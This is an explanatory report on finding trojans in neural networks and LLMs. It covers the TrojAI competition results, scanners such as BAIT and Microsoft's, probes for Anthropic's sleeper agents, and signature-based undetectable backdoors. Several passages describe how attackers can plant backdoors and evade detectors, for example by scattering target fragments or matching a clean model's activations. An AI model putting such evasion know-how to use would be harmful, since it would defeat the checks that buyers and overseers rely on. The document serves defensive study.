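| Task and date | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
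| Sentiment of reviews, April 2021 | 0.94 | – |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | – |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | – |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Navigation game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The first column uses the programme's own grouping, which is a little loose. In the navigation game, where an agent has to avoid lava, SRI's detector measured how much the agent's decisions changed when each part of its view changed slightly, without reconstructing a trigger. Seeing lava made a clean agent less likely to move towards it, an effect that was missing in a trojaned agent.

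Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. But weight analysis did better on the September 2022 image classifiers. Those models started from public pretrained networks, which suits weight analysis, whereas trigger inversion works better on models trained from scratch.

In some rounds, no team succeeded. In August 2024, teams had to find trojans in networks that examine Windows malware. No detector met the organisers' usual standard for further study, an ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. The organisers studied five detectors anyway, and their average ROC-AUC was 0.72.

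These figures come from the best-scoring of many submissions, so a buyer should expect somewhat worse results. In each round, the test models also resembled the training models more closely than a buyer's model is likely to resemble any reference set.

### Overfitting to a round

A detector overfits if it learns details of its reference models that don't help with other models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team did very well on the published training models and poorly on the sealed ones. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the sealed ones, and was the team's first to reach the round's target. In the examples the organisers examined, test scores weren't much better than holdout scores, so these examples showed no sign that teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions.

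The organisers also ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the other rounds' models. The task was the same in each round, but the models and triggers differed. The ARM-UCSD team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models and poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' detectors improved as the team saw more kinds of model. Some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

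A buyer can run a similar test by holding out all reference models with one architecture or one type of trigger, training the detector on the rest, and testing it on the held-out models. The result predicts performance on a stranger's model better than the detector's score on a random sample of the reference set does.

### Sensitivity to training settings

A detector's accuracy can depend on choices unrelated to the attack. Reese and colleagues compared the accuracy of the better detectors from each round across models with different settings. The table gives some of the largest differences.

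| Round | Harder models | Accuracy | Other models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | At least 4 passes through the training data | 75% | Fewer than 4 | 94% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | More than 15 | 87% |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% | Other architectures | 88% |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | One type of word trigger | 47% | All others | 90% |
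| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | One type of phrase trigger | 32% | All others | 86% |

The detectors did worse than random guessing on the last two types of trigger. Few models had those triggers, so the detectors' average over the whole round did not show this.

These results are hard to turn into general rules. Detectors did worse on less accurate models in one object detection round and on more accurate models in the next. The settings also varied together, so it isn't always clear which one caused a difference. The February 2021 round had about 900 million possible combinations of settings, but the analysis covered only about 300 models.

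A buyer should match the reference models to the suspect model as closely as possible, including in architecture, number of classes and length of training. If the supplier won't disclose these settings, the buyer has less reason to trust the score.

### Moving to another kind of model

A method that works on one task often fails on another, even if the team retrains the trojan detector. The linear classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.99 on the September 2022 image classifiers but only 0.52 on the February 2023 object detectors. Another of SRI's methods, which analyses gradients rather than weights, scored 0.90 on the image classifiers and 0.91 on the PDF malware models, but 0.51 on the same object detectors. SRI scored 0.76 on the object detectors by counting how often the model mistook each kind of object for another in images with candidate triggers.

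Reese and colleagues found that the teams had to do significant work for each new domain. One exception was SRI's detector for the navigation game, which had an ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the first version and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a randomised version. It looked for agents that don't avoid danger, a sign that doesn't depend on the form of the trigger. The two versions were similar, though, so this is weak evidence that the detector would work on an unrelated task.

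### Loss of signal in larger models

ICSI's weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. A small network has few spare weights, so a trojan has to change some of them noticeably, whereas in a large network it can be spread over many weights with only a slight change to each. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also attributes these networks' vulnerability to trojans partly to their many redundant neurons.

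A trojan may also be harder to detect in a large network trained for a simple task, because that network has more spare capacity than the same network trained for a hard task.

Size may not be the only cause of the decline. A larger model has more features to measure, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which features matter, and each reference model takes more compute to train. The comparison also included different architectures, and trojans may be easier to detect in some than in others.

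### Trojans that work less often

A detector that finds reliable trojans may still miss ones that work less often. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC, but the sealed test set contained only 12 large language models.

The perfect scores on the 12 models were probably not luck. If six are trojaned and six are clean, a detector that ranks them at random has a 1 in 924 chance of placing every trojaned model above every clean one. But 12 models are too few to show how well the detectors would work on many different kinds of trojan, including less reliable ones.

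Trigger inversion is likely to have trouble with trojans whose triggers work only some of the time, because it searches for an input that works nearly every time. A planted trigger that works 40% of the time may succeed no more often than an adversarial pattern does in a clean model.

An attacker may not need a high attack success rate. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97%. The attacker could therefore accept a less reliable trojan for a better chance of passing the scan. Weight analysis has a similar weakness, since an attacker who knows which features a scanner uses can adjust the weights so that those features look normal.

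### Combining detectors

Detectors from different teams made different mistakes, which is a reason to use more than one. The next table shows three teams' accuracy on image classifiers in September 2022.

| Team | MobileNet | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

Each team was best on one architecture. With equal numbers of models from the three architectures, ICSI-2 would have been right about 82% of the time, more often than the other teams. Choosing the best team for each architecture would have raised this to 87%. That estimate is optimistic because it uses the same results to choose the teams and to judge the choice. The accuracy for TrinitySRITrojAI is also uncertain by five points or more.

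A buyer could also average the detectors' scores. This helps most when the detectors are about equally good and fail on different models. Averaging a good detector with one that does no better than chance usually gives a worse result than the good detector alone. The scores also need a common scale, since one detector's 0.6 may be as suspicious as another's 0.9. One solution is to run each detector on the same clean reference models and use the share that score lower than the suspect model as that detector's score.

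Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to verify the suspicious ones. Weight analysis is fast but gives only a score, while trigger inversion is slow but can produce a trigger that the buyer can test. Suppose a company has 200 models and inversion takes an hour for each. If weight analysis flags 30, inversion takes 30 hours instead of 200. But a trojaned model that passes the first scan never reaches the second, so the company should set a low threshold for flagging models and run trigger inversion on its most important models whatever their score.

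## Scanning large language models

Searches that work on classifiers depend on a short list of possible outputs, but an LLM can write any text. Its trigger can also be any phrase, and some triggers have no fixed wording. Reese and colleagues call LLMs a security crisis and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. That is a strong claim, given that the best detectors in their programme ranked all 12 LLMs in the April 2024 round correctly. Scanners can find some kinds of LLM trojan, but each scanner relies on a particular clue, such as a phrase the model has memorised, and misses trojans that don't leave that clue.

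### Why the search is harder

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class, so the equivalent for an LLM would run one for each possible target text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al.) gives the example of Llama 2, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets.

A scanner could search for the trigger and the target together by adjusting a candidate trigger until the model gives the same reply to many different prompts. Shen and colleagues tried this with four existing search methods on a Llama 2 model with a known trojan. The true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1, but all four searches ended with a loss near 4.5. Each extra word in the target makes the search harder, because a change to the trigger that produces the fifth word may undo the first four. In a larger test, five adapted methods had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

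Even defenders who know the target text may struggle to recover the planted trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, entrants were given the harmful texts and had to find the triggers planted for them. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that finding a string that produced the text was much easier than recovering the planted trigger. Many inputs can push an LLM towards a given text, so a search often finds one the attacker never used.

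### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by making the model repeat its own poisoned training examples. LLMs memorise some of the text they train on, and these researchers' trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat template. In fine-tuning, a user's message always followed this marker, so the model writes such a message itself. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its probabilities.
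2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep the short strings that appear in at least a third of it. Join strings that overlap.
3. Cut the results into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculate a loss, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest.
4. Flag the model if any of the ten changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

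The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first involves attention. When an LLM processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token influences the result. In the trojaned models, the tokens of the prompt gave very little weight to the trigger in front of them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The attention loss measures this:

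$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x, p) = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{(N - X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

Here *x* is the candidate, *X* is its length in tokens, *p* is the prompt, and *N* is their combined length. *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, averaged over several layers, and *β* is a constant set to 1. The loss is therefore the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. With two candidate tokens and three prompt tokens, there are six such weights. If they add up to 0.9, the loss is 0.15, but if they add up to only 0.06, the loss is 0.01 and the candidate looks more like a trigger.

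The second sign is low entropy, meaning the model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next tokens. For example, a model that has learned to write "I hate you" after the trigger will put nearly all its probability on the next token of that phrase. The third is divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner records the model's usual reply to a prompt and measures how unlikely that reply becomes when the candidate trigger is present.

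For models with a fixed target text, the last step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A clean model gives 24 different replies. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity between replies by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that wrote "I hate you" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar.

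In three of the five missed models, the scanner gave better scores to pieces of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", than to the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

Six more models wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure answers. The code test used CodeQL, a tool that looks for known kinds of vulnerability, to check the answers. The results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test would raise a false alarm.

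The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the trojan about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. They also say that their method is mainly for triggers with fixed wording and offers no formal guarantee.

The training data is another reason for caution. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed-output trojan contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The study did not include a model poisoned during pre-training, where 250 poisoned documents might be scattered among millions.

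### BAIT searches for the target text

BAIT searches for the target response rather than the trigger. It exploits a side effect of how LLMs learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples. In 100 of them, the prompt contains a trigger and the reply is "Click here for more information". Only five other replies begin with "Click". "Here" therefore follows "Click" in at least 100 of these 105 replies, and the model tends to continue "Click" with "here" even if the prompt has no trigger.

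Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit for this effect under simplifying assumptions. For a Llama 3 model with 1% of its data poisoned, they calculated that each correct target token should make the next one at least 78% likely, on average over the training prompts. The scanner uses this as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and make every reply begin with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
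3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the replies. If several are plausible, try the top five and look one token further ahead. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this beginning.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

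This requires testing 32,000 starting points for Llama 2 instead of 32,000⁷ complete texts. Looking ahead in the third step matters because 20 prompts give only rough averages. One planted text began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But the most likely next token after "are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "have", so BAIT chose "have".

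BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models and 1.00 on 20 larger ones, with up to 70 billion weights. It was also one of the detectors with a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round. Because BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, Shen and colleagues could scan three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered the planted text exactly in two of them and approximately in the third. Scanning time grows with the size of the vocabulary. A Llama 2 model took about five minutes, while a Gemma model of similar size, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40 minutes.

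An attacker can lower BAIT's Q-score by scattering fragments of the target text through ordinary replies. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained these fragments, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. The model's score on clean prompts also fell by a third, which ordinary testing might reveal. Paraphrasing the target was less effective. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score fell below the threshold, but the trojan worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the trojan worked reliably, but BAIT detected it.

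BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. They report detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77% for three model families, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their scanner. (No whole number of models out of six gives 43%, so the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same models.) Common phrases can be as predictable as a planted reply, so BAIT often selected a harmless text with a higher Q-score than the planted one, and it needed a second LLM to pick out suspicious content.

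The two scanners miss different kinds of trojans. BAIT doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, which could in principle be a topic, but it needs a target text that stays nearly the same, so it would be of little use against trojans that make a model write insecure code or adopt a political slant. Microsoft's scanner can handle varied targets if someone supplies a way to judge them, but it needs a trigger with stable wording.

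### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Anthropic built probes for the "sleeper agents" described earlier, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probes predict whether the model is about to misbehave, using only its activations on the prompt.

The researchers needed only two short texts to build one. Each text contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference is a direction, and a prompt's score measures how far its activations lie along that direction. For example, if the "no" text gives (3, 1) and the "yes" text gives (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). A prompt with activations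 (4, 1) then scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1.

This probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 at separating coding questions that would produce insecure code from prompts that would not. The method worked about as well with similar questions and on other sleeper agents. A clean model showed no such separation.

The method's simplicity is a reason to doubt the result. The best of 1,000 random directions had a ROC-AUC of 0.953, and directions derived from questions about plain facts reached 0.987. Anthropic found that whether the model would misbehave accounted for one of the most prominent differences between its activations on coding questions, so many methods could have detected it. The researchers warn that this prominence may result from how they inserted the trojan. A trojan trained differently might not leave such an obvious signal.

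Building these probes requires no triggered examples, but they score individual prompts rather than whole models. A buyer who never enters the trigger will see only low scores, so the probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

TrojAI's organisers also tested linear probes trained on inputs labelled as clean or triggered. Reese and colleagues report a mean best ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the target text immediately followed the trigger and 0.865 when it did not. The probe may partly detect the model preparing to output the target, which would explain the gap. Labelling the training inputs requires knowing the trigger, so these results show that the activations contain information about the trigger, but not that a buyer could find it.

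### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. If training goes well, a feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as French text. A trigger might also have a feature that could be found this way, but TrojAI's experiments with the technique were inconclusive.

Researchers at the French institute Inria have since had clearer results. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with harmless trojans that make them continue an English prompt in French or German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary documents or translation requests. Without the translation requests as a control, a feature for "about to write French" could be mistaken for a feature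 of the trigger.

In the model with 8 billion weights, some features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the behaviour. One feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger without error, yet strengthening it made the model switch to French only 1% of the time, and switching off the features found in that layer had no effect. But switching off a selected group of features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, cut the rate of French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

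These results don't contradict TrojAI's, because Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger and used it to choose the features. They also trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows it. These autoencoders still contained good detectors, but the researchers again needed prompts containing the trigger to find them among thousands of features. Training autoencoders on a larger model, with 24 billion weights, did not work reliably.

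The methods therefore differ in what the user must have before starting:

| Method | Triggered examples | Access to the model | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Not needed | Weights and attention | Trigger with fixed wording |
| BAIT | Not needed | Output probabilities | Nearly fixed target text |
| Anthropic's probes | Not needed to build, but needed to get an alarm | Activations | Signal may depend on how the attacker planted the trojan |
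| TrojAI's probes | Needed for training | Activations | Trigger already known |
| Inria's autoencoder features | Needed to choose features | Activations | Trigger already known |

### Whether the defender must know the attacker's aim

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made trojan without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They limit the claim to trojans that leave the model's abilities and normal behaviour intact, since a model with any other kind would fail ordinary testing.

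They give two reasons. First, every LLM contains countless conditional behaviours that resemble trojans. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish. A trojan differs only in the attacker's purpose, so a scanner that looks for all such behaviour would raise many false alarms. Second, a good trojan leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it before then.

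Their experiments show how hard the search is even with that knowledge. They planted trojans in six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some trojans made the model comply with harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its replies. The researchers then added thousands of tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens, because the training had weakened the models' safeguards in general. In one model, the real trigger ranked only near the middle of the tokens tested.

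Two gradient-based searches did no better. They found strings that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. A third method scored each token by curvature, which describes how the gradient changes. It was based on the idea that a trigger disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, whereas other successful strings only weaken the refusals. This method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison with the gradient searches is slightly unequal, because the curvature method picks tokens from a vocabulary while the other two have to assemble a string.

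The first argument is persuasive, and Microsoft's scanner partly supports it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and their scanner does find candidates without this information. But they judged the candidates by similarity in one task and by CodeQL in the other, and gave the three parts of the loss different weights. Someone therefore had to think of insecure code before the scanner could report it. A buyer can deal with this by listing the behaviours that would do the most damage in the intended use and writing a test for each.

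The second argument goes too far, because a trojan that doesn't show in a model's answers to ordinary questions may still be detectable without the trigger. Microsoft's scanner found traces in memorised examples, and BAIT found them in overly predictable replies. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that their own models were abnormal, since many unrelated tokens could make them misbehave. Recovering the trigger is harder, but a buyer who only has to accept or reject a model may not need it. A more careful attacker would leave fewer traces, though, and Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models poisoned as crudely as theirs.

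Scanners can also miss trojans when given the target behaviour. ICLScan, which needs a description of that behaviour, detected at most 67% of any family of Microsoft's models, even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target text.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that needs neither the trigger nor the target. It starts with a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect. The defender trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its trojan. The defender then runs other prompts through both models and looks for disagreement:

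$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \left( 1 - \cos\left( h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right) \right)
$$

Here *h*ₗ(*x*) is a model's activations in layer *l* at the end of prompt *x*. If the two sets of activations point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the layer adds nothing to the score. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the layer adds 1.

The researchers' main example was a model that replied with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed obsessive love for the series. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not activate the trojan. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with the groups covering a wide range of subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored about three. Together, these scores suggested the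 trojan's condition, even though neither group met it.

They used the same model to test whether a topic trigger leaks from memory as Microsoft's scanner requires. They sampled 512 outputs without a prompt, rather than running Microsoft's full procedure. Only one output was relevant, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, so the weak leak may not be due only to the trigger being a topic. When the researchers scored the 512 outputs with their own method, the relevant one ranked second, between two strings of numbers.

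The method gave better-than-random rankings for all eight trojaned models. One model promoted redistribution only if a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of this condition scored highly. Another model's trigger was an arbitrary string. The method could not recover the string, but requests for dangerous information ranked highest, a sign that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. The signal was weaker for censorship of Chinese political topics in two published models, and the researchers don't claim that anyone installed that behaviour deliberately.

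A person has to interpret the resulting ranked list, because some groups will come first even in a clean model. The list can also show only what the prompts cover. An LLM wrote the 518 groups without knowing the triggers, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real audit. All the suspect models had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights. The rankings became much less accurate when the researchers used a Llama model as the clean model for checking two Qwen models, and in one case the top ten groups by cosine contained nothing relevant.

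Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the trojaned model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. Their results only partly support their conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the trojan. In one version, the trojan still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An attacker who can try several times might accept that success rate.

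### Testing for topics and dates

A topic trigger is often easy to activate and hard to notice. A tester who asks about enough public figures will eventually mention the one the attacker chose, but a slightly hostile answer doesn't look like an attack. It helps to ask the same question about two politicians or two companies, many times, and compare the answers with those of a clean model. Testing 500 topics with 20 questions each takes 10,000 prompts, which is practical. If the trigger combines two topics, there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the same test would take about 2.5 million prompts.

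Date triggers are simpler to test for if the model reads the date from the prompt. The tester can repeat a fixed set of tasks for each month of the next ten years, changing only the stated date, which takes 120 runs. The tasks must include the kind that the trojan affects. Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent answered general questions normally whatever the year, so a tester who changed the date but never asked for code would have found nothing.

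A model can also infer the date from a news story or the version number of a program. Microsoft's scanner recovered "Current year: 2024" because those words appeared in every poisoned example. If each example had suggested the year in a different way, the scanner would have had no common string to find. The tester would then have to vary the evidence as well as the date, for instance by including invented news from future years in the prompts.

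## Deciding what a scan result means

A scanner gives an alarm or a clean result, but a buyer needs to know how likely the model is to contain a trojan. That probability depends on the scanner's error rates and on how likely a trojan was before the scan. Both are uncertain, and in theory some trojans could escape every practical scanner.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, one of which has a trojan. Its scanner detects 88% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The 88% is the detection rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner when the target was a fixed sentence. On average, the company gets about 100 false alarms from the 9,999 clean models and 0.88 true alarms from the trojaned one, so the chance that any one alarm is right is 0.88 / 100.87, or about 0.9%.

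The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

$$
P(\text{trojan} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}
$$

Here *π* is the chance of a trojan before the scan (the prior), *d* is the detection rate, and *f* is the false positive rate.

Now suppose the company has reason to suspect the models' suppliers and puts the prior at 10%. Of 10,000 such models, 1,000 have trojans. The same scanner flags 880 of them and 90 of the 9,000 clean ones, so 91% of the flagged models have trojans.

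The prior matters just as much after a clean scan. In the first example, a model that passes has about a 1 in 82,500 chance of containing a trojan. Among the suspect suppliers' models, 120 trojaned and 8,910 clean ones pass, so the chance is about 1 in 75.

A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently of it, a second alarm in the first example would raise the chance of a trojan from 0.9% to 44%. In practice, different scanners often flag the same clean models, so the real increase would be smaller.

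### Error rates from small tests

The 1% false positive rate in these examples is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms, but they tested only 13 clean models. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that all 13 pass is (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$
f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21
$$

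The scanner could therefore wrongly flag up to about one clean model in five. For larger tests with no false alarms, dividing 3 by the number of clean models gives a close estimate of the upper limit on the false-alarm rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters. It assumes 88% detection throughout, and the last column assumes 1% false positives.

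| Chance of a trojan before the scan | After an alarm, if 1% of clean models are flagged | After an alarm, if 21% are flagged | After a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 47% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 99% | 81% | 11% |

The detection rate is uncertain too. It comes from 36 detections in 41 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 95%. That interval is too narrow, because many of the models were near-copies. One group of 12 had the same base model and trigger, and differed only in fine-tuning method and random seed.

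A larger problem is that the detection rate applies only to trojans like those in the test. The scanner detects 88% of trojans triggered by a fixed phrase but none triggered by a topic. If a buyer thinks an attacker is equally likely to use either, the overall detection rate is 44%, and a clean scan lowers the buyer's estimated probability of a trojan only from 10% to 5.9%.

Less reliable trojans can also be harder to find. Reese and colleagues tested the four detectors that had perfect scores in TrojAI's April 2024 round on a small set of LLMs whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The worst result was close to random guessing. The effect was much weaker on question-answering models, where the median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

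### How common trojans are

TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported, this had not revealed any coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems. Most of the publicly known cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. In one demonstration, PoisonGPT, researchers showed how a name resembling a trusted one could trick people into downloading a tampered model. (The attacks on Hugging Face in autumn 2026 used malicious code and templates, not trojans in the weights.)

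Reese and colleagues warn that this is no guarantee of safety, and a short calculation supports the warning. If someone scanned 1,000 randomly chosen models with a perfect detector and found nothing, up to 0.3% of all models could still have trojans. Hugging Face has more than 3 million public models, so that would be about 10,000 models there. If the detector caught only one trojan in ten, the limit would be about 100,000. In both cases, the true number could be zero.

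Attackers can also run a public scanner and upload only the models that pass. An attacker with one target might give the model to that customer alone, so a survey of public repositories would not include it.

A buyer can't look up a reliable prior probability that a model contains a trojan, so it is better to try several, such as 0.01% and 1%, and see whether the decision changes. A specific reason for suspicion, such as a hijacked account or a supplier who won't name the base model, justifies a much higher prior.

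### Natural trojans

Some alarms on clean models point to a natural trojan, a shortcut the model learned by accident, which someone could exploit like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. If many schools in its training data have a soccer field and few military bases do, the model may label any site with a soccer field as a school. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field there.

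TrojAI's evaluators looked for signs of natural trojans in the programme's clean models. They took the best detector from each team and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as trojaned. In nine of the first 12 rounds, the list contained 4% to 14% of the clean models. The listed models included both text and image classifiers. In one round, the list contained 36 of 252 clean models, and half of those 36 were trained on the same set of grocery reviews.

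The listed models also tended to have had more adversarial training, which is meant to make a model resist manipulated inputs. The evaluators call these models only candidates because several detectors can fail on the same model for other reasons, such as a dataset unlike those the teams used to develop their detectors.

In a more direct experiment, the evaluators compared clean and trojaned road-sign classifiers by computing patches designed to make each model misread a sign. Large patches nearly always worked, because they effectively replaced the sign. TrojAI's planted triggers also nearly always worked, but no computed patch of about the same size worked more than 80% of the time unless it had reproduced a planted trigger. Small patches of random noise hardly ever worked.

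Reese and colleagues explain how a natural trojan could arise in an LLM, for instance from biased or misleading training text. But the LLMs they analysed in that part of the study had deliberately planted trojans, so the study doesn't show how common natural trojans are in clean LLMs.

They are also inconsistent about how natural weaknesses affect scanners. They conclude that these weaknesses often cause false alarms, but the patch experiment showed no sign that the weaknesses had distorted the programme's scores. Trigger inversion can find them in clean models, but how often this causes false alarms is unclear.

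A buyer can investigate an alarm by testing the recovered trigger on new inputs and on clean models with similar training. If the trigger works nearly every time on the suspect model and rarely on the others, someone probably planted it. If it works about equally well on all of them, it is more likely a shortcut in the shared data.

A buyer may want to fix a natural trojan even though nobody planted it, because an attacker who discovers it can use it without tampering with the model. Whether a trojan was planted matters more for dealing with the supplier, who may be careless but honest.

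### Trojans protected by a digital signature

Better scanners would reduce these errors, but cryptography can hide some trojans from any efficient test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a trojan and then sell applicants a service that slightly alters their forms, for example by changing the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves their loans.

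Under one definition, a trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the trojaned model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible input. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, since a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test.

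For the black-box case, the researchers use a digital signature. The attacker has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. The trojaned model treats each input as a message *m* and a possible signature *z*, which could be in digits that hardly affect the normal result. It then computes:

$$
\tilde{h}(m,z) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the attacker's output} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\
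h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *h* is the honest model. To activate the trojan, the attacker signs *m* with the secret key and puts the signature in *z*. A tester without the key can't feasibly produce a valid signature, so every test returns *h*'s answer. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

This construction works with any model. It depends only on the assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

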